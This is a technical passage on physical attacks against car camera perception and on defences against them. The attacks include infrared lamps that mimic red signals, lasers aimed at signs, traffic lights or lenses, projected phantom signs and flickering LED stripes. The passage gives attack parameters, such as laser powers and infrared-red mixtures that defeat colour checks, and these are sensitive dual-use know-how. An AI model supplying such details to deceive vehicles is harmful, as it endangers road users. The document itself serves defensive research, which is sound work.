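### Different spectra with the same colour

Two different spectra that produce the same channel values in a given camera are metamers for that camera. A spectrum sampled every 10 nanometres from 400 to 1,000 nanometres contains 61 numbers, which the camera reduces to three. Many different spectra therefore give the same three values, and no processing of those values can tell them apart.

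The filament tail lamp has such a metamer on the assumed camera. Take 100 units of infrared at 780 nanometres, where the sensitivities are 0.47, 0.30 and 0.27, and add 12 units of visible red at 630:

R = 100 × 0.47 + 12 × 0.80 = 56.6

G = 100 × 0.30 + 12 × 0.10 = 31.2

B = 100 × 0.27 + 12 × 0.05 = 27.6

The ratios are 0.55 and 0.49, compared with 0.56 and 0.50 for the filament lamp. The difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. A person would see only a dim red lamp, but the camera would record it as several times brighter.

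A red LED is much harder to imitate with invisible light. The blue-to-red ratio of a mixture of wavelengths always lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its components. On the assumed camera, that ratio is 0.57 at 780 nanometres and rises at longer wavelengths, so no mixture of near-infrared light can come close to the LED's 0.06. The test can therefore reject every invisible lamp if it accepts only LEDs, the light's rim is measurable and the camera's blue filter leaks enough infrared. Metamers become a threat when the test's limits are wide enough to accept filament lamps.

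An attacker may also put an ordinary red LED in a dummy housing. The LED has the same spectrum as the genuine light, not just the same apparent colour, so no measurement of its colour or spectrum can distinguish the two.

### What a full spectrum adds

A spectrometer measures each narrow band of wavelengths separately, so it can distinguish most metamers. *Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) uses a spectrometer to protect photoelectric sensors, which shine a lamp at a receiver and detect an object, smoke or liquid from the change in the light that arrives. An attacker can deceive such a sensor by shining another lamp at the receiver.

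Lightbox learns to recognise the sensor's own lamp. Lamps of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing variations in their chips, coatings and lenses. The spectrometer measured 3,648 values between 500 and 1,100 nanometres. The software kept the part of the spectrum where the lamp shone and scaled it to remove differences in brightness. It then trained a neural network to distinguish between 11 to 20 lamps of one model. A second program used the network's learned features to define the range of spectra that the genuine lamp produces, and rejected anything outside it.

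The researchers tested three LED models and four laser models, including red LEDs at 620 to 660 nanometres and infrared lamps at 850, 875 and 880 nanometres. The false source was always another lamp of the same model, which is the hardest case to detect. When the lamp shone directly at the receiver, accuracy ranged from 97.1 to 99.8 per cent. When the light came off a reflector, accuracy was 98.8 and 99.1 per cent for two infrared lasers but only 89 per cent for a green one, whose signal was weak. The overall accuracy given in the paper's summary is above 99 per cent, which is higher than most of the separate results for this kind of attack.

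Kim and colleagues also simulated an attacker who combines up to 50 lamps of the right model to copy the genuine spectrum. Lightbox accepted fewer than 20 per cent of the copies. Room light of 793 lux did not reduce its accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 97 per cent over four weeks of continuous use.

Other changes had a much larger effect. Lightbox worked through acrylic, water or smoke if it had been trained with the same material in the light's path, but its performance fell significantly when the material changed. Precision also fell to 48 per cent or less when the researchers trained it with an infrared laser 50 centimetres away, then moved the laser 20 centimetres closer or turned it by 15 degrees. They consider this sensitivity to position an advantage, because an attacker who records the spectrum from a slightly different place cannot copy it exactly. On a moving car it would be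 a fault, because the distance and angle to every genuine lamp change continuously, as do rain and fog.

A car also cannot learn the spectrum of every individual lamp it meets. It has to decide whether an unfamiliar lamp belongs to a permitted type, and a false light built from a standard red LED does. The fine differences that Lightbox uses would show only that the lamp was new to the car, which is also true of most genuine lamps.

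A few extra bands might be enough for the easier task of separating infrared lamps from genuine ones. Suppose a camera had two more kinds of pixel, one sensitive only around 780 nanometres and the other only around 940. A red LED would register in neither. A filament tail lamp would register in both, with nearly 50% more photons arriving at 940 than at 780. The mixture of infrared and red that matched the filament lamp in three channels would register strongly at 780 and hardly at all at 940, so the software could reject it. To match the filament lamp in all five channels, the attacker would have to add a second infrared lamp and balance its strength against the first.

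## Projections on signs and roads, and lasers aimed at signals or lenses

The reflection test and the colour test both depend on predicting how a genuine object would look. That prediction changes when an attacker shines light onto a real sign, into a real traffic light or into the camera's lens, or projects a sign where none exists.

### Infrared light on a real sign

When an infrared laser hits a sign, a camera without an infrared-cut filter records the sign's normal appearance plus the infrared light that the painted surface scatters. Sato and colleagues used laser powers of 45 to 115 milliwatts outdoors at night and 52 to 226 milliwatts by day, with spots covering 7 to 17 per cent of the sign. As a car approached at up to 13 km/h, recognition software misread the sign in 80 to 100 per cent of the images.

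The scattered light would be almost impossible to find on the road. A 45-milliwatt spot on a surface that reflects half the infrared sends about 0.007 watts per steradian towards the asphalt, compared with 3.1 from the infrared lamp in the earlier calculation. At the same height, the spot would leave a patch about 1 per cent as strong as a genuine signal's. A sign without a laser spot also leaves no patch, so a missing patch has a likelihood ratio of 1.

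The colour test is harder to apply to a sign than to a lamp, because a sign's recorded colour depends on the light falling on it. However, the same white paint usually appears in several places on a sign, and software could compare them. If white paint has red, green and blue values of 120, 120 and 120, and the laser adds 30, 14 and 22, the spot's values are 150, 134 and 142. Its green-to-red ratio is 0.89, while that of the white paint beside it is 1. A plain shadow would darken part of the sign and leave the ratio almost unchanged, but a nearby tail lamp could also alter it. This comparison is an inference from the physics, and no published detector uses it. Sato and colleagues' colour and speckle detector checks for fixed ranges of colour instead.

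They also tested PatchCleanser, a defence against small altered areas in an image. It covers one part of the image after another and checks whether the software's answer stays the same. This works poorly for traffic signs because covering one digit can change the speed limit the software reads. In simulated attacks, PatchCleanser certified a wrong reading for 54 per cent of attacked images and 13 per cent of unattacked ones. Its mask was 9 pixels wide and the laser spots were about 10, which may explain some of the failures, but a 12-pixel mask did not solve the problem.

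The infrared torch that Zimmer and colleagues used lights the whole sign through a printed film, which casts small squares of shade. Most of the sign takes on a false colour, while the shaded squares keep their ordinary colour. With a 12-watt lamp two metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of images from a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h.

General defences made this attack succeed less often but did not stop it. In simulations of a dimly lit sign, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time without a defence, 62 per cent after one kind of smoothing, 68 per cent after another, and 63 per cent when the researchers had trained the recognition software on attacked images.

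Zimmer and colleagues then built a detector that divides an image into regions and raises an alarm when the number of regions exceeds a threshold. The squares of shade add edges to the sign, so the detector finds more regions than usual.

| Images | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary camera | 22 shapes | 98% of 400 | 0% of 54 |
| Moving car | 9 shapes | 75% of 1,158 | 3.4% of 476 |

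The stationary camera provided only 54 unattacked images, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 6.6 per cent. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same images they tested it on, which tends to make results look better than they are. A distant sign shows fewer shapes, so a car would need a rule for changing the threshold as it approached the sign. The method would probably miss a single laser spot, which adds only one or two shapes.

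### A laser inside a traffic light

Traffic lights with filament bulbs have a mirror behind each bulb. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, found that this mirror scatters a laser beam shone into the housing, so the whole lens appears lit. The false light therefore has the same position and shape as a real signal. The green lens passes green and blue laser light, the red and yellow lenses pass red and yellow, and all three pass infrared.

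The researchers tried the attack on three programs that recognise traffic lights. Five milliwatts of visible laser light, about as much as a laser pointer emits, or up to 100 milliwatts of infrared could change the result, although the attack failed for some combinations of program and colour. In one trial, with the camera moving towards the signal at 2.6 km/h, the program misread a red signal as green in 86 per cent of the images and a green one as red in all of them. All the trials were indoors, in no more than 110 lux.

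The reflection test should be more useful against these lasers than against an infrared lamp with a wide beam, because the lasers have low power. Five milliwatts of green light at 532 nanometres is about 3 lumens. If the housing scattered this evenly over the hemisphere in front of it, it would send about 0.5 candela towards the road, compared with 100 from the genuine signal in the earlier example. For a camera without a filter, a 150-milliwatt infrared laser would leave a patch of reflected light about 4 per cent as strong as a genuine signal's. A missing patch would therefore raise the odds of a false light more than ninefold on a dry, unlit road, but would hardly change them under street lighting.

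No one has measured this, and the detector by Wang and colleagues would need changes to use it. Their software examines only reddish lamps, so it would ignore a laser that made the green lens light up. It would also have to attribute a red patch on the road to the genuine red signal above.

The colour test would give different results for different lasers:

| Laser and lens | Likely result of the colour test |
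|---|---|
| Red, 650 nm, in the red lens | Accepted, because the wavelength is legal for a red light |
| Green, 532 nm, in the green lens | Possibly rejected, because genuine green signals are usually bluer |
| Infrared, 780 nm, in the red lens | Hard to separate from a filament bulb |
| Infrared, 780 nm, in the green lens | Rejected, unless the pixels are saturated |

An infrared laser aimed at the red lens is hard to detect by colour. The attack needs an old signal with a filament bulb, and the bulb also emits infrared, so its channel ratios are close to the laser's. In the green lens, the same laser looks magenta, while the researchers' unfiltered camera recorded the genuine green signal as blue. Software that knew which lens was lit could therefore tell the two apart.

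Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest two checks but test neither. Software could look for the unusual texture of infrared laser light, or for two lamps lit at once, since the genuine lamp normally stays lit during an attack. The second check fails during a power cut, when the laser provides the only light. It would also need an exception in countries such as Britain and Germany, where red and amber shine together before green.

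### A laser in the lens

A laser aimed at the camera adds light to the image without lighting the scene. In the rolling-shutter attack described earlier, from *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the laser lays a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the image. The attack worked best on the AR0132AT, a sensor that the researchers believe Tesla used, where it turned red into green in 30 per cent of attempts and green into red in 86 per cent. The averages across all five cameras were 21 and 45 per cent.

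The road could, in principle, reveal the attack. A traffic light is usually high in the image and the road in front of it is low, so a narrow stripe across the lamp would miss the road, and the asphalt would still have a faint red glow below a signal that looked green. A wider stripe might tint the road as well, but software could remove an even tint by comparing the glow with the asphalt beside it. Attackers also have reason to keep the stripe narrow, because Yan and colleagues found that wide stripes often stop the software from detecting the traffic light.

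This is an inference, since Yan and colleagues did not examine reflections on the road. It holds only where a genuine signal leaves a measurable glow, which excludes daylight and most single images under street lighting. The 2021 detector would miss the mismatch if red became green, because it ignores green lamps. If green became red, the detector would find no red patch and report an infrared lamp, so the driver would get a justified warning that gave the wrong cause.

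The colour test is a simpler check. The laser stripe also covers the black housing around the lamp, so subtracting the housing's pixel values from the lamp's removes the laser light. The next example uses invented pixel values from before the camera applies its tone curve.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 160 | 10 | 8 |
| Black housing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Light added by the laser | 10 | 240 | 40 |
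| Lamp inside the stripe | 170 | 250 | 48 |
| Housing inside the stripe | 15 | 245 | 45 |
| Lamp minus housing | 155 | 5 | 3 |

The lamp looks green in the image, but the difference is still red. Measuring a lamp's rim already requires this subtraction, so it would add little extra work. The subtraction fails if the laser saturates a channel, although a black housing with a green value of 255 would itself be suspicious. No one appears to have tested this either.

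Yan and colleagues propose changing the sensor so that it exposes its rows in random order or starts each image at a random row. They did not build such a sensor, but in a simulation, random order scattered the stripe across the whole image.

### Projected signs and GhostBusters

An attacker can project a picture of a sign or a pedestrian onto a wall or road, or display one on a hacked billboard. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call these pictures phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system). A Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a pedestrian the researchers had projected onto the road.

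A solid sign and a projected one respond differently to the light around them. White and black paint reflect fixed shares of the light that reaches them, so the contrast between them stays the same as the scene brightens. A projector can only add light, which means the black parts of its picture are as bright as the bare wall. The contrast of the projection is

contrast = (E_ambient + E_projector) / E_ambient

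where E is illuminance. The table assumes a projector that adds 100 lux, white paint that reflects 80 per cent of light and black paint that reflects 5 per cent.

| Ambient light | Painted sign | Projected sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lux | 16 : 1 | 101 : 1 |
| 10 lux | 16 : 1 | 11 : 1 |
| 1,000 lux | 16 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 |

The projection almost disappears in daylight, so this attack works best at night. The car's headlamps also help the defender, because they wash out a projection but make a reflective sign brighter.

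Nassi and colleagues built a detector called GhostBusters, which checks a sign after the recognition software has found it. Four small neural networks examine different versions of the image. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application, describes how the software prepares them:

| Network | Input | Typical clue |
|---|---|---|
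| Light | The sign, with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values | Unusual brightness |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Context | The sign's surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A sign with no post |
| Depth | The movement of each pixel since an earlier image | A flat picture of a solid object |

A fifth network combines values from an inner layer of each of the four networks. These values contain more detail than a verdict of real or false. The whole system takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

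The light network learns from examples which patterns of brightness belong to real signs. It does not measure ambient light or calculate how a solid sign should reflect it. Its input contains only the sign, so it cannot directly compare the sign with the wall or road around it. This makes it a much looser test of reflection than looking for a lamp's glow on the road.

The researchers recorded real signs while driving through a city at night, and phantoms while driving past nine surfaces. They trained GhostBusters on 20,432 images and tested it on 5,108. It detected 99.4 per cent of the phantoms with no false positives, and the AUC was above 0.99. It reduced the average success rate of phantoms against seven sign detectors from about 90 per cent to below 1 per cent.

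The figure of zero false positives needs careful interpretation because the researchers set the threshold to achieve it. If half the test images showed genuine signs, the true rate could still be about 0.14 per cent, or higher because successive images from a car are not independent. If the researchers divided the images at random, the training and test sets showed many of the same signs and surfaces, so the results are weak evidence of performance on surfaces outside the nine used. All the recorded phantoms were projections, so performance against a billboard, which is smooth and emits its own light, is also uncertain.

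Reflected light cannot account for most of the result. The full committee of four networks performed better than any network alone or any group of three, but in 90 per cent of the images at least one network disagreed with the others. At least one must have been wrong each time, so the four had an average error rate of at least 22.5 per cent. An earlier version had no depth network and still reached an AUC of 0.99 (IACR, 2020). A single network trained on the whole task found 97.6 per cent of phantoms without a false positive, only 1.8 percentage points fewer than the committee.

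The committee's greater advantage may be its resistance to deliberate deception. The researchers tested it against eight standard methods of altering an image to fool a network whose workings the attacker knows. The committee's accuracy was, on average, more than 50 per cent higher than that of any single network. These methods normally change pixel values directly, which gives the attacker more freedom than a projector does. An attacker who projects a sign onto a smooth wall to get past the surface network may still be caught by the context network, because few real signs hang on walls like that.

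An infrared spot on a genuine sign would be harder for GhostBusters to detect. The sign is in the right place and has the right depth, so only the light and surface networks could detect the spot, and the researchers did not train them on infrared.

The depth network also has a possible weakness. Methods that measure movement between images usually assume that a point keeps the same brightness. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that broke this assumption with nine flashing infrared lamps on a moving plate. One motion-estimating network's score rose from about 0.82 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 means the network detects no movement. The plate moved at no more than 33 centimetres per second, and the camera was at most 1.2 metres away. The paper proposes no defence.

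GhostBusters measures movement with an older method that relies on a similar assumption, so flashing lamps might disturb it too, though You et al. did not test this. Their lamps erased or scrambled the apparent movement but did not imitate that of a solid sign, so they could make GhostBusters reject a real sign rather than accept a phantom.

### Flickering light on a real sign

The similarly named GhostBuster is a separate defence against a different attack. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, lit a sign with an LED that changed colour too quickly for people to notice. A camera with a rolling shutter records this light as coloured stripes. For each colour channel, the value in row v is

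I(v) = A + B · g(v)

where A is the value under ambient light, B is the amount the LED would add at full strength throughout the exposure, and g(v) is the LED's average relative strength while row v is exposed. With a long exposure, every row averages over several flashes, g(v) becomes nearly constant and the stripes fade. The researchers could not force a chosen misreading at an exposure of 1/250 second, but they could at 1/750 second or less.

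The attack uses visible light, so an infrared-cut filter would not stop it. The reflection test is no more useful here than against the other attacks on signs. The colour test could work if the software compared rows of the image, because the paint on a real sign does not change colour in bands that run straight across lettering and borders.

GhostBuster makes this comparison by separating colour from brightness and subtracting each row from the next. It then looks for rows in which the colour changes in the same direction across almost the whole width, and reports an attack if such rows make up more than 10 per cent of the sign's height. It ignores results from the top and bottom fifths, where a sign's own borders can look like stripes.

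| Detector | Simulated images: true / false positive rate | Road images: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Row comparison | 96.6% / 0% | 95.9% / 1.5% |
| Neural network | 100% / 0% | 73.8% / 0% |

The researchers trained the neural network on simulated stripes, and it missed a quarter of the real ones. The row comparison is based on how the camera creates the stripes, and its true positive rate barely changed on the road. Stripes from flickering street lamps could trigger the row comparison, although Guo and colleagues saw none on signs when they surveyed city streets.

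When GhostBuster finds stripes, a second program tries to restore the sign. After restoration, the recognition software correctly read 70.8 per cent of the images it had previously misread. It also read every unattacked sign correctly, so a false alarm does little harm to recognition. Protection was weaker over whole drives. The software read every image correctly in 5.8 per cent of trials, and misread fewer than a fifth of the images in 52.9 per cent.

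Software might also look for readings that change from one image to the next, but both recent attacks on signs can produce steady errors. Zimmer and colleagues recorded a sequence of 163 images in which all but one gave the same false reading. Guo and colleagues built a detector that measured how much the readings varied over 45 images. When they set it to raise false alarms in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases, it missed the steadier form of their attack 73 per cent of the time. Allowing false alarms in 19.5 per cent of cases reduced the miss rate to 13 per cent.

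## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding what the vehicle does

The best alarm threshold for a detector depends on how rare false lights are and on what the car does after an alarm.

### What an AUC of 0.82 means on the road

Estimating a true positive rate from the AUC of 0.82 that Wang and colleagues reported requires an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of genuine and false lights follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

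AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.82 gives d / √2 = 0.915, so d = 1.29. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of genuine lights lies 1.645 standard deviations above their centre, and the share of false lights above it is

true positive rate = Φ(1.29 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.35) = 36%

For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold lies at 2.326 and the detector catches Φ(−1.03) = 15 per cent.

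Suppose a car meets one false light for every thousand genuine ones.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 genuine lights | Real alarms per false light | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 200 | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 36% | 50 | 0.36 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15% | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 1 | 0.036 | 3.5% |

Wang and colleagues plotted the detector's curve but gave no values for points on it, and its true shape may differ from the bell-curve model. The shape affects how many false lights the detector catches at the 5 per cent setting, even if the area stays at 0.82. A curve made of two straight lines that meet at a false positive rate of 18 per cent and a true positive rate of 82 per cent would catch only 23 per cent of them. A curve that rises to a true positive rate of 64 per cent before the first false alarm, then runs straight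 to the top right corner, would catch 66 per cent.

A false positive rate of 5 per cent is too high under either curve shape, because even a detector that caught every false light would raise 50 false alarms for each real one. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 39 per cent of alarms would be real under the more favourable curve, compared with 3.5 per cent under the bell-curve assumption. The far left of the curve therefore matters most, and the AUC gives almost no information about it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends calculating the area only up to a tolerable false positive rate, and reporting the share of alarms that are real.

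In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. Erbacher found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUC of 0.88 gave about 12 false alerts for each true one when 2 per cent of cases were attacks.

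### False alarms per hour

Suppose a car examines 200 genuine red lamps, including tail lamps, in an hour of night driving and decides once whether each is genuine. A false positive rate of 5 per cent would cause ten false alarms an hour, 1 per cent would cause two an hour, and 0.1 per cent would cause one every five hours.

One false light per thousand genuine ones is also a very high rate, since this car would meet a false light every five hours. At one per million, it would meet one every 5,000 hours of driving, and the 5 per cent setting would produce almost 140,000 false alarms for each true alarm.

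False-alarm rates per image are harder to convert to rates per hour. Kühr and colleagues' colour detector raised two false alarms in about 27,000 images, or 15 minutes of video. If the images were independent and resembled ordinary driving, that is eight false alarms an hour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 29. But the two false alarms might have been successive images of one reflection, and a rule requiring three flagged images in a row would then have suppressed them.

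### What more images can add

Successive images share the same lamp, road, weather and camera, and differ mainly in random noise and small movements, so an error with a lasting cause tends to recur. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, gives the example of locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from image to image, but errors caused by the reflectance of the car's surface persist.

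If the errors in any two images have correlation c, averaging the scores of n images is worth as much as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent ones. The distance d between the bell curves grows by a factor of √n_eff. The next table applies this to one second of video, assuming that the AUC of 0.82 describes single images.

| Correlation between images | Independent images that 30 are worth | False lights caught at a 5% false positive rate |
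|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 42% |

With a correlation of 0.8 between images, averaging even an unlimited number of them would catch only 42 per cent of false light sources. Averaging reduces photon noise and the effect of a raindrop crossing the lamp. It does not help when a lorry covers the lit asphalt throughout the approach, or when a filament bulb emits infrared in every image.

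Looking for inconsistencies between images has a similar limit. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a method that finds a detector's mistakes by checking whether an object disappears from one image to the next. If the detector misses the object in every image, there is no inconsistency, so the method misses the mistake.

The average error rate can also hide dangerous runs of consecutive missed detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that, in experiments with a self-driving car following another vehicle, the length of these runs affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A false-light detector that misses the light in every other image may still be useful, but one that misses it for the first two seconds of an approach may react too late.

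Collecting images also takes time. A car at 50 km/h covers the infrared lamp's ten-metre range in 0.7 seconds, which is enough time for at most 21 images.

### Combining the two checks

Likelihood ratios put the reflection test and the colour test on a common scale:

odds after both checks = prior odds × LR_reflection × LR_colour

On the dry, unlit road in the earlier calculation, a missing patch had a ratio of 9.8, provided the infrared lamp left no patch of its own. No comparable figure exists for a colour test on lamps. At night, the colour-and-speckle detector by Sato and colleagues had a ratio of 92 / 6.7 = 14 for signs. If a colour test on lamps did as well, the two alarms together would have a ratio of 135 and would raise odds of 1 in 1,000 to 0.135, a probability of 12 per cent.

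This multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently for lamps of the same kind. Glare and rain make that unlikely. Light scattered by a dirty windscreen can hide the patch on the road and add white light to the lamp's rim. Rain darkens the asphalt, and drops on the glass blur the rim.

The next table gives invented error rates for genuine lamps. The checks' errors are independent within each condition, and the overall rates match those used above.

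| Condition | Share of genuine lamps | No patch found | Colour alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Glare | 10% | 55% | 49% | 27% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.7% | 2.8% |

If the two checks failed independently, multiplying their overall failure rates would give the share of genuine lamps that fail both, 0.67 per cent. The actual figure is 2.8 per cent, because almost all the double failures occur in glare. If 90 per cent of infrared lamps trigger both alarms, the correct likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.028 = 32, and the probability of a false light is 3 per cent, not the 12 per cent obtained by multiplying the rates.

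Software that can recognise glare should use a separate ratio for each condition. In clear conditions, two alarms have a ratio of about 900 and raise the probability to 47 per cent. In glare, the ratio is 3.3 and the probability stays at about 0.3 per cent. These figures assume that infrared lamps trigger the alarms equally often in both conditions, which a test would need to confirm.

### The costs of the two errors

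Ignoring a genuine red light can kill people. Hu's *Red light running* reports that US crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people and injured more than 135,000 in 2023. Half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles hit by the red-light runner.

Cars with driver assistance have also failed to stop. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on a US investigation, describes six crashes, four of which caused injuries, in which Teslas using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software entered junctions on red. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed an 82-year-old man while the car's driver assistance was on. Neither report attributes the crashes to false lights, but they show what could happen if a detector caused a car to ignore a genuine signal.

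A needless stop is usually less serious. Red-light cameras provide a rough comparison because they reduce red-light running but increase sudden stops. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covered 132 sites, where right-angle crashes fell by 25 per cent and rear-end crashes rose by 15 per cent. It assigned separate costs to the two types of crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cost-benefit analysis from 132 red-light camera treatment sites* puts the net benefit at about $39,000 per site per year, or $50,000 excluding crashes that only damaged property.

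A sudden stop is less likely to cause a rear-end crash if the following car has automatic emergency braking. *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), from the US insurers' research institute IIHS, estimates that red-light cameras increase rear-end crashes by 21 per cent if no cars have it and by 14 per cent if all do.

A stop for an infrared lamp could be more dangerous than these figures suggest, because the driver behind sees no signal and has no reason to expect the vehicle to stop. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Daimler trucks that allegedly braked for objects they had misidentified. The agency lists 347 incidents, including 24 crashes or fires.

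The costs determine how much evidence each response requires. The car should take a step if

likelihood ratio × prior odds > C_genuine / C_false

where C_genuine is the cost of taking the step when the light is genuine, and C_false is the cost of not taking it when the light is false. The table uses invented cost ratios and prior odds of 1 in 1,000.

| Step | C_genuine / C_false | Likelihood ratio needed |
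|---|---|---|
| Save the images for later study | 1 / 1,000 | 1 |
| Warn the driver | 1 / 50 | 20 |
| Ignore the red light | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, an alarm from the 2021 detector has a ratio of 36 / 5, or about 7, at the 5 per cent setting and 15 at the 1 per cent setting. Neither is high enough to justify a warning. The ratio of 36 at the 0.1 per cent setting is high enough, but that setting catches fewer than one false light in twenty-five. Two alarms in clear conditions have a ratio of 900, which easily justifies a warning but is about a thousandth of what the car would need to ignore the light.

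### Choosing a response

Wang and colleagues propose only one response, alerting the driver. This is useful against an infrared lamp because the driver can't see infrared light. A message such as "Red signal ahead: please confirm" prompts the driver to look, and a driver who sees no red light can override the car. The message has to come early, since people usually need more than a second to react. An alert doesn't help in a driverless car or against a visible red lamp that looks genuine.

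Slowing down is the best first response to a suspicious red light. The car would have to brake for a genuine one anyway, so braking early and gently has little downside. If the light is false, gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react. From 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car in 32 metres, and hard braking at 8 stops it in 12. If the car detects the lamp from only ten metres away, it can't stop in time either way.

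Obeying a suspicious green light is dangerous because a laser may be making a red signal look green. Even weak evidence of an attack may therefore justify slowing down and checking for cross traffic, but stopping abruptly at a genuine green light could cause a rear-end crash.

A map can show whether a traffic signal belongs where the camera sees one. Suppose the map has no entry for 1 per cent of the genuine signals a car meets, such as temporary ones at roadworks, and no entry for 70 per cent of false ones. A missing entry then has a likelihood ratio of 70 in favour of a false signal. The map also gives the distance to a listed signal, so the software can check whether the lamp's size in the image is plausible. But Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could fit infrared LEDs to a real traffic light, and the false light would then appear where the map lists a signal.

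Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are more useful against false tail lamps than false traffic signals, because they can show that no vehicle surrounds the lamps but cannot detect the colour of a signal. A traffic signal could also broadcast its state by radio. *Phantom of the ADAS* argues that such communication might reduce, but not eliminate, the opportunities for projected phantoms. The same probably applies to false lamps, since many junctions and older cars would lack the equipment.

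The car should ignore the light only after confirmation from a source that does not share the camera's weaknesses, such as an attentive driver or an authenticated message from the signal. Without confirmation, the car should stop if it can do so safely. While it waits, it can collect more images and check whether the road's appearance changes with the lamp. If the lamp never changes, a driver or remote operator can decide whether to proceed, as they would at a broken signal.

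### A test plan

A useful trial would count each approach to a lamp as one measurement, however many images it produces. The developers would choose all thresholds at one group of sites and then test them unchanged at another. The test needs separate sites because errors might cluster in certain conditions. *Failing to Learn* gives tree-lined streets, low sun and certain viewing angles as examples.

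| Factor | Conditions to include | Failure this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Several models, one of them new to the software, with and without infrared-cut filters | Colour limits that fit only one sensor |
| Light and weather | Daylight, dusk, street lighting and darkness; clear air, rain and fog | Both checks failing together |
| Road | New and worn asphalt, concrete; dry, damp and wet | Wet streaks that pass as patches |
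| Distance | 10, 20, 50 and 100 metres | Alarms that come too late, or rims with too few pixels |
| Genuine lamps | LED and filament signals, tail lamps, roadworks signals | False alarms from unusual but legal lamps |

The number of genuine lamps to test depends on how low a false positive rate the test must demonstrate. If n independent genuine lamps produce no false alarms, the false positive rate is below about 3 / n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 lamps without a false alarm, or about 4,700 with one. The 75 unattacked daytime images in the trial by Sato and colleagues could have shown at best that the rate was below 4 per cent.

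Repeated approaches at one site are not independent, so the formula for correlated images applies here. With ten approaches per site and a correlation of 0.2, 2.8 approaches provide as much information as one independent measurement. The trial would then need about 8,400 approaches at 840 sites. Measuring a true positive rate of 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 independent false lights, or 690 approaches at 69 sites. Measuring a separate rate for wet roads would require a sample of that size on wet roads alone.

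The developers should also run the software on ordinary driving, where shop signs, brake lights and dirty windscreens appear as often as they normally do. To show that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, they need about 300 hours without one. They can use recorded video if it preserves the raw pixel values. For each false light, they should record when the first alarm came, how far away the car was at that moment, and the longest run of images without an alarm. They should also publish how often both checks failed together.

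A separate team that knows exactly how both checks work should then try to defeat the detector, with time to adjust its lamps after each attempt. It could aim a small red lamp or a second infrared lamp at the asphalt, mix infrared with red to imitate a filament bulb, or switch a false light in time with a genuine signal. The results should list each method separately, because an attacker will choose the one that works best, and an average would hide how often that method succeeds.

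As a control, the team should include an ordinary red LED in a dummy housing, with the same colour, beam and mounting as a genuine signal. A detector that flags the dummy much more often than the genuine signal has probably learned to recognise the housing or the test site.

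## Blocking infrared at the lens, and the false lights that remain

An infrared-cut filter removes infrared light so that software doesn't have to detect it, but it has no effect on false lights that people can see.

### One sensor, with and without a filter

Kühr and colleagues recorded their spinning bar of infrared LEDs with a Sony IMX708 sensor, first without a filter and then with one, and ran two recognition networks on the images to identify the sign. Both networks misclassified every image taken without the filter but correctly classified every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. The result was the same when the bar displayed a full circle instead of two sectors.

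That confidence is about normal for the two networks, which averaged 97.9 and 71.5 per cent on a stop sign when the bar was spinning with its LEDs off. The filter also did better than the same researchers' colour detector, which missed between 1 and 45 per cent of attacked images, depending on the test.

The test used low-power LEDs at a single wavelength, 860 nanometres. A stronger lamp aimed straight at the camera could still show through a filter. The next table shows how much power three attacks would need to look equally bright through a filter that passes 1 per cent of the infrared.

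| Attack | Power without a filter | Power with the filter |
|---|---|---|
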